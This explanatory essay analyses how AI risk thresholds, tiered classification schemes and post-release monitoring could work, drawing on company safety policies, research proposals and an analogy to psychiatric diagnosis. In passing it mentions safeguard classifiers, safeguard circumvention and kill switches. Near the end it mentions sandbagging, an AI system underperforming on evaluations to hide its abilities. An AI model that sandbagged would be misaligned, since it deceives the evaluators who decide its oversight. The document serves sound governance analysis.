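The strongest evidence for capability thresholds is companies' work on safeguards. Anthropic says that the need to comply with ASL-3 led it to develop increasingly accurate classifiers, which screen users' prompts and the model's answers and block dangerous material. It also found that it could implement the standard at a reasonable cost. Anthropic is assessing its own policy here, and it might have built some of these tools anyway. But the link is plausible, because the policy made the safeguards a condition of release, and delaying a release is expensive. Other companies later introduced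 similar classifiers for biological weapons.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted capability-threshold frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its first policy. Laws such as California's SB 53 now require large developers to publish such frameworks. Publication lets a regulator compare what a company does with what it promised.

Naming a threshold also obliges a company to say where its models stand relative to it. OpenAI's framework required it to decide whether GPT-6 Astra was Critical, when it could otherwise have just described the model as "very good at security work". Anthropic likewise made dated statements about its threshold, from "less than a factor of 2" to "met", that outsiders could compare with METR's findings. A profile of scores with no thresholds would have contained more information, but each company could then have avoided saying whether its model had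 reached a given level.

A threshold does not ensure that the safeguards tied to it work. Anthropic's classifier had a gap for eleven months while ASL-3 safeguards were officially in place, and the label did not show this. The company found the problem and disclosed it in a Risk Report, which is a reason to publish regular reports as well as assign levels.

The thresholds also failed to create the shared understanding of risk that Anthropic had hoped for. The company says they had some effect of this kind, but that government action on AI safety stayed slow and politics shifted towards competitiveness. There was never a clear moment when its models crossed the biological threshold. The research threshold did lead to an announcement, but it was based on forecasts outsiders could not see. People who already doubted the danger had little reason to change their minds.

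Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development. This was the most drastic step so far, and no threshold triggered it automatically. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy had made explicit that the company may pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it. This lets Anthropic act while the evidence is still ambiguous, but it gives competitors and regulators no agreed point at which to do the same.

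## Proposals that combine scales with tiers

Several recent proposals score AI systems on one or more scales and set a few thresholds, each tied to an action. They aim to give companies and regulators agreed points at which to act while keeping the detailed measurements.

### Why a continuous risk may still need a line

A company that releases some models and withholds others because of their risk already has a cut-point, even if an unwritten one, above which it would not release a model. Leaving the cut-point unstated makes it harder for outsiders to criticise and lets the company change it between releases without anyone noticing.

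A limit also works better if people agree on it before the risk is estimated. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable once they have estimated it, and that setting a limit beforehand prevents this. A limit also ties the estimate to a decision, whereas a company without one can produce a worrying estimate and do nothing. Setting the limit early also gives engineers time to build safeguards, which can take months.

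But a company that can't move the limit has more reason to lower its estimate of the risk. Koessler and colleagues accept that such estimates are uncertain and subjective enough to allow this. They suggest using outside assessors, or having different people estimate different parts of the risk so that it's harder for anyone to steer the total. For a biological attack, one person might estimate how much a model helps with planning and another how much it helps with obtaining materials.

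This argument for tiers justifies only as many tiers as there are different actions. If a regulator can only allow or block a system, three of the four boundaries in a five-tier scale don't affect the decision. The argument also gives no reason to discard the score after assigning a tier.

### Smooth and stepped duties

Many legal duties could rise gradually. In *Smooth and Bumpy Laws* (2014), the legal scholar Adam Kolber pointed out that a slightly careless person who injures someone may owe millions of dollars, while a person who took a little more care would owe nothing. Yet both carelessness and the amount owed can vary by degrees. Kolber calls a law smooth if a gradual change in conduct leads to a gradual change in the legal result, and bumpy if such a change sometimes makes a huge difference and sometimes none. He thinks many bumps are hard to justify.

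An AI regulator could apply this idea to outside audits. For example, a stepped rule might require 1,000 hours of auditing for any system with a hazard score of 60 or more, while a smooth rule might require 50 hours for every point above 40.

| Hazard score | Hours under the stepped rule | Hours under the smooth rule |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | 250 |
| 59 | 0 | 950 |
| 61 | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| 80 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

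If a test has a standard error of 4 points, a typical error changes the smooth duty by 200 hours. Under the stepped rule, the same error leaves the duty unchanged for most systems but changes it by 1,000 hours for those near the line. Under the smooth rule, a developer also benefits from reducing a score from 80 to 70 and has no special reason to aim for 59.

The main objection to the smooth rule is that it takes more work to apply. Under the stepped rule, a rough test is enough for a system that would obviously score about 45, but the smooth rule needs a precise score for every system above 40. It also gives every developer a reason to dispute a few points, although each dispute would have smaller consequences.

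The objection that duties which rise smoothly with a score are unpredictable is weaker. Income tax rises with income, and taxpayers can still work out what they owe. A published formula is as predictable as a published threshold, provided that everyone measures the input in the same way. AI evaluators don't yet have such a measure for most hazards, and they would have to show that a five-point difference in score matters as much at 45 as at 75. Smooth scaling therefore suits audits, monitoring and fees better than release decisions, and only where the score is good enough to support a formula.

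### How psychiatry combined the two

Psychiatrists have used mixed systems to classify personality disorders. Older manuals listed about ten types, such as paranoid and borderline, but many patients met the criteria for several types at once, and taxometric studies found almost no evidence that the types are natural categories.

The World Health Organization dropped most of the types from ICD-11, the edition of its disease classification that took effect in 2022. A clinician first decides whether a patient has a personality disorder at all, and then rates it as mild, moderate or severe. Below the line is "personality difficulty", which doesn't count as a disorder. The clinician can also note any of five traits:

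- negative affectivity, a tendency to feel distressing emotions;
- detachment from other people;
- dissociality, or disregard for others;
- disinhibition, or acting on impulse;
- anankastia, or rigid perfectionism.

ICD-11 uses tiers for severity and a coarse profile for everything else. It also keeps one of the old types as an optional "borderline pattern". Some clinicians and researchers had pressed to keep it, partly because clinics had built treatments around that diagnosis.

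The American Psychiatric Association was more cautious. Its 2013 manual, the DSM-5, kept the old categories for official use and printed a mixed system in a separate section as an alternative model. There, the clinician rates a patient's problems with identity, self-direction, empathy and intimacy on a scale from 0 to 4, and a diagnosis requires at least a 2. The model then defines six of the old disorders by combinations drawn from 25 narrower traits. A borderline diagnosis, for example, requires at least four of seven listed traits, at least one of which must be impulsivity, risk taking or hostility.

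In 2013, the psychologist Leslie Morey and colleagues tested the cut-point of 2 with ratings from 337 clinicians, who each assessed one of their own patients. The cut-point identified 85 percent of the patients who had a personality disorder under the old criteria and correctly excluded 73 percent of the rest. That is a fair match, but the test calibrates the new scale against the categories that the scale's designers wanted to improve.

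How well raters agree depends heavily on how they make the ratings. In the DSM-5 field trials, two clinicians interviewed each patient separately. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.54 for borderline personality disorder under a draft of the new criteria and 0.28 for major depression. For the severity scale, Johannes Zimmermann and colleagues (2014) found a reliability of 0.51 for single ratings by untrained students who watched recorded interviews. Tore Buer Christensen and colleagues (2018), using trained raters and a structured interview, found a reliability of 0.96 when the raters watched the same recording and 0.75 when different raters interviewed the patient on separate occasions. AI evaluators will probably also agree more when they read the same test transcript than when each runs the test themselves.

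Clinicians seem to find the mixed systems usable. Morey and colleagues reported in 2014 that the 337 clinicians rated the alternative model at least as useful as the old categories in most respects, though the old categories had an advantage in ease of use and in communication with other professionals. In a 2019 study led by Sophie Hansen, 163 mental health professionals rated ICD-11 as slightly more useful than the previous edition. Both studies collected opinions, and neither showed that patients got better treatment. The ratings are still evidence against the worry that busy professionals can only work with types.

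### From acceptable harm to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues would begin with the harm that society is willing to accept, whereas AI companies usually begin with a worrying ability. A regulator or company first sets a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of a harm. Analysts then build a risk model that traces how an AI model's abilities could lead to that harm. They use the risk model to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and set the capability threshold there.

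Suppose a regulator decides that releasing a model may add at most 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a major cyberattack on a power grid. Analysts expect 20 groups to try such an attack with the model's help, and think each has a 10 percent chance of getting past the model's safeguards. The added risk is then roughly

20 × 0.10 × the increase in a group's chance of success

The increase must therefore stay below 0.5 percentage points, and a model that helps attackers more than this exceeds the capability threshold. If the developer improves the safeguards so that only 1 percent of groups get past them, the limit rises to 5 points. But if the number of groups could be anywhere from 5 to 80, the original limit could range from 2 points down to 0.125, a sixteenfold difference.

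Because of this kind of uncertainty, Koessler and colleagues would let risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. Capability thresholds would remain the main trigger for safeguards, since testers can measure capability more reliably than risk. Starting from risk makes limits more consistent, because a limit in deaths or dollars applies equally to cyberattacks and biological weapons, while two capability thresholds set separately may allow very different amounts of harm.

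Other industries have methods for setting risk limits, but there is no obvious number to copy. Koessler and colleagues report that the yearly probability regulators accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. They base their proposal on practice in other industries and did not try the full procedure on an AI model.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought experts together to discuss tiers based directly on expected harm. The resulting memo, *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), suggests levels such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", each with responses fixed in advance. A developer would forecast a system's tier before training, check it during and after training, and check it again after release if the danger changed, for example because someone found a new way around the safeguards. Adding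 safeguards could move the system to a lower tier. Developers might choose the cheapest sufficient measures themselves, or a regulator might require particular ones, such as protection against theft.

In the memo's illustration, an 85 percent chance of a minor harm and a 1 percent chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95 percent chance of the minor harm and a 5 percent chance of the serious one might both be unacceptable. These numbers fit awkwardly with four tiers of expected harm. For the minor harm, the "risky" and "dangerous" tiers would have to fit between 85 and 95 percent, a range over which expected harm rises by only 12 percent. A designer who fills in a grid cell by cell can easily create such problems, as with other risk matrices, so it would be safer to set the tier boundaries on the expected-harm scale first.

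Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity is a good place to start, because companies already record attacks and small incidents will probably come before large ones. Where risks cannot be quantified, they would base tiers on scenarios, and where scenarios fail, on capabilities. They find the severity of losing control of an AI system especially hard to estimate, so one of the gravest hazards might have the least quantitative tiers. The experts did not classify any real systems to see whether they would agree.

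### Twelve scores and a rule for the highest

A business with dozens of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, can't build a risk model for each one. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) offers a questionnaire instead. The user scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including its autonomy, the sensitivity of its data, how reversible its actions are, and its "blast radius", or how widely a failure could spread. Each score has a description. For reversibility, 1 means fully reversible, 2 partially reversible, and 3 irreversible or likely to set off further harm. Raters in Aiken's experiment did better when levels described something observable, as these do.

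ARC puts any agent with a 3 in the top tier, because averaging the twelve scores would hide a single serious danger. Suppose an agent scores 3 on one measure because it can permanently delete a company's records, and 1 on the other eleven. Its average is 1.17, which looks safe.

| Scores | Average | Highest score | ARC tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven 1s and one 3 | 1.17 | 3 | 3 (high) |
| Ten 1s and two 2s | 1.17 | 2 | 2 (medium) |
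| Twelve 2s | 2.00 | 2 | 2 (medium) |

An agent in the low tier needs measures such as documentation and activity logs. The medium tier adds controls such as a kill switch, and the high tier can involve outside validation, reports to regulators and approval by the company's board. A separate five-level rating of the agent's autonomy can also raise its tier.

Liu and colleagues include the average to separate low risk from medium risk, but under their rules it never affects the tier. An average of 1.5 or more requires at least one score of 2 or 3, which already puts the agent above the low tier. In effect, ARC uses the highest score alone. This accounts for a single severe danger but misses combinations of moderate ones. An agent with twelve scores of 2 gets the same tier as an agent with two, although moderate autonomy, confidential data and several ways to send data out could be much more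 dangerous together.

Using the highest score also magnifies scoring errors. Suppose an agent should have no 3s, and a user has a 5 percent chance of wrongly giving a 3 on each of the 12 dimensions. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong 3 is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent. Adding dimensions to make the assessment more thorough would increase false alarms.

Liu and colleagues scored seven typical kinds of agent as illustrations, and none fell in the low tier. The coding tool, which only suggests text for a programmer to accept, was rated medium risk, although elsewhere in the framework they expect such tools to be low risk. They gave the purchasing agent a 1 for authority to act, which means "read-only or advisory", even though they describe these agents as able to carry out payments. A 3, which means full authority to execute transactions, would have moved the agent from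 the medium tier to the high one.

These are only examples, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may interpret the scores differently. But the examples show how much can depend on one number, so ARC needs to be tested for agreement between raters as much as the EU's categories do.

### Tracking a system after release

A system's tier can become outdated as people come to rely on the system more. Engin and Hand propose monitoring three dimensions throughout a system's life: decision authority (whether people or the AI make the final decision), process autonomy (how far it runs without supervision) and accountability (how responsibility is divided). Hospitals, for example, could count how often doctors override a diagnostic tool. If doctors rejected 20 percent of its recommendations in the first month and 1 percent a year later, the tool might in effect be making the final decisions,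 even though it is still officially classed as advisory.

The cuts remain, as points where oversight has to change. Engin and Hand give four examples:

- People can no longer check every output, so they have to check a sample.
- People can no longer follow how the system works, so they have to judge its results.
- The system goes from giving advice to making decisions.
- Several systems begin to act together, so watching each one separately is not enough.

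Proposals that combine scales with tiers would keep legal tiers such as the EU's for basic requirements and use the dimensions to adjust oversight within each tier. They also advise against moving the boundaries between categories too often, because revising them after every small change would mean reacting to noise and would leave companies unsure of the rules.

Engin and Hand accept that measurement is the main difficulty. If doctors override a tool less often, they may have stopped paying attention, or the tool may have improved. To tell which, a hospital would need independent experts to review a sample of cases. The proposal has no standard way to score the three dimensions, and no trial has shown that two assessors would give a system the same scores.

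In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose automating this kind of monitoring. Their model uses a system's inputs and outputs to estimate the hidden risk posed by its data, its hardware and the AI model itself. Each estimate is a bell curve that narrows or shifts as evidence comes in.

In their example, a clinician asks an AI assistant about taking two medicines together. The assistant confidently replies that no special monitoring is necessary, although CENTRY had predicted a cautious answer with 96 percent probability. CENTRY attributes the surprise mainly to the assistant's data. Its estimate of the data risk has an average of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.25, on a scale where risk is elevated above zero. The risk rating is the probability that the true value is above zero:

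Φ(0.50 / 0.25) = 0.977

Two cut-points then determine the response:

| Rating | Response |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.30 | No change |
| Above 0.30 and up to 0.90 | Switch off the doubtful source and use an approved one |
| Above 0.90 | Also require two approved sources to agree before a confident answer |

The assistant is rated 0.977, so it gets the strictest response. Banerjee and Raju prove that a higher rating never leads to a weaker response, as long as the designer orders the responses by strength.

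The rating in this example measures confidence that the risk is elevated, not how large the risk is. An estimate of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.25 gives a rating of 0.66. If better data cut the standard deviation to 0.05, the rating would rise to 0.977 and trigger the strictest response, even though the estimated excess would be just as small. An estimate of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 1.0 would get the same rating, although its estimated risk is twenty times as large. The general model allows other formulas, so a designer could avoid this problem by using the probability that harm exceeds a level that matters.

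Banerjee and Raju invented the numbers and have not yet tested CENTRY experimentally. Some of its mathematical guarantees also require accurate estimates of how often a system will exceed its risk limit. Checking these estimates would require records of real failures, which are scarce for the most serious harms.

### A rule with an undecided zone

Some systems will still score close to a threshold under any of these proposals. British nuclear regulators use two thresholds. They treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between the two, operators must reduce the risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate. This middle zone covers moderate risks, however well they are measured, but a similar rule can deal with uncertain measurements.

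Suppose a stricter tier begins at a hazard score of 60. A system is "clearly below" if its score is more than 1.645 standard errors below 60, "clearly above" if it is more than 1.645 standard errors above 60, and "undecided" otherwise. If errors are normally distributed and all true scores are about equally plausible beforehand, a system at either edge of the undecided range has a 5 percent chance that its true score is on the other side of 60.

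The undecided zone shrinks as the test improves. The last column assumes that systems' true scores average 50, with a standard deviation of 8.

| Standard error | Test tasks needed | Undecided zone | Systems that score in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Original number | 53.4 to 66.6 | 32% |
| 2 | 4 times as many | 56.7 to 63.3 | 15% |
| 1 | 16 times as many | 58.4 to 61.6 | 8% |

The Oxford memo's "safety buffers" follow the same principle. Caputo and colleagues would make them smaller as measurement error falls, and larger for higher tiers, where mistakes do more harm. But testing on more tasks reduces only chance error, so a developer who used a smaller buffer without checking for sandbagging would be overconfident.

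The rule also needs a default for undecided systems. Suppose a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a missed danger as a loss of *k* (9 in the earlier example of a safety margin). If *P* is the chance that a system is dangerous, releasing it has an expected loss of *k* × *P* and restricting it has an expected loss of 1 − *P*, so restriction is better whenever *P* is greater than 1 / (1 + *k*).

| How much worse a missed danger is (*k*) | Restrict if the chance of danger exceeds | Score at which restriction begins (standard error 4) |
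|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | 60.0 |
| 9 times | 10% | 54.9 |
| 19 times | 5% | 53.4 |
| 99 times | 1% | 50.7 |

If a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should restrict every undecided system. If it is 99 times as bad, even some systems in the "clearly below" zone need restrictions, so the cutoff for that zone should depend on how bad each error is, not on the 5 percent convention. The default can also be to leave undecided systems unrestricted. If a hospital's warning system saves many lives and its possible faults are minor, withdrawing it by mistake could be the worse error.

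*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certification process in which a system fails by default if there is too little evidence. A public authority sets a maximum failure rate and the conditions under which it applies. Testers calculate an upper bound on the system's true failure rate, and the system passes only if that bound is below the maximum. In the simplest version, a system with no failures in *n* random trials has a true failure rate below about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. Meeting a maximum of one failure in 1,000 trials would therefore take about 3,000 trials without a failure, and meeting the aviation standard for critical functions, one failure in a billion hours, would take about three billion hours without one.

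Levy and Perl's method needs less data because it assumes that certain confidence scores follow a bell curve, at least after a mathematical adjustment. On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, its estimates were within 1 percent of exact calculations. But the assumption doesn't hold for every kind of input. The method also covers only random disturbances, not deliberate attacks, so it is better suited to a car's automatic brakes than to a chatbot that criminals are trying to misuse.

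A cautious default also gives developers a reason to improve their tests. Suppose a system scores 55 with a standard error of 4, so its classification is undecided and it faces restrictions. If a better test gives the same score with a standard error of 2, the system is clearly below the line and the restrictions end. Under a lenient default, a developer whose system scores 64 would prefer the worse test, because the better one would place the system clearly above the line.

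The measures for undecided systems should be easy to reverse, such as limiting release to certain users. Monitoring can increase gradually with the chance of danger, which makes the jump at each edge of the zone smaller. However, Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity" shows that doubt can last a long time, and a developer might be content to leave a system undecided if the temporary measures are lighter than the permanent ones. A regulator could set a deadline after which an undecided system counts as clearly above the line. If no available test can settle the question, the system would then be fully restricted despite the doubt, so a regulator should set a deadline only if it is prepared to enforce that result.
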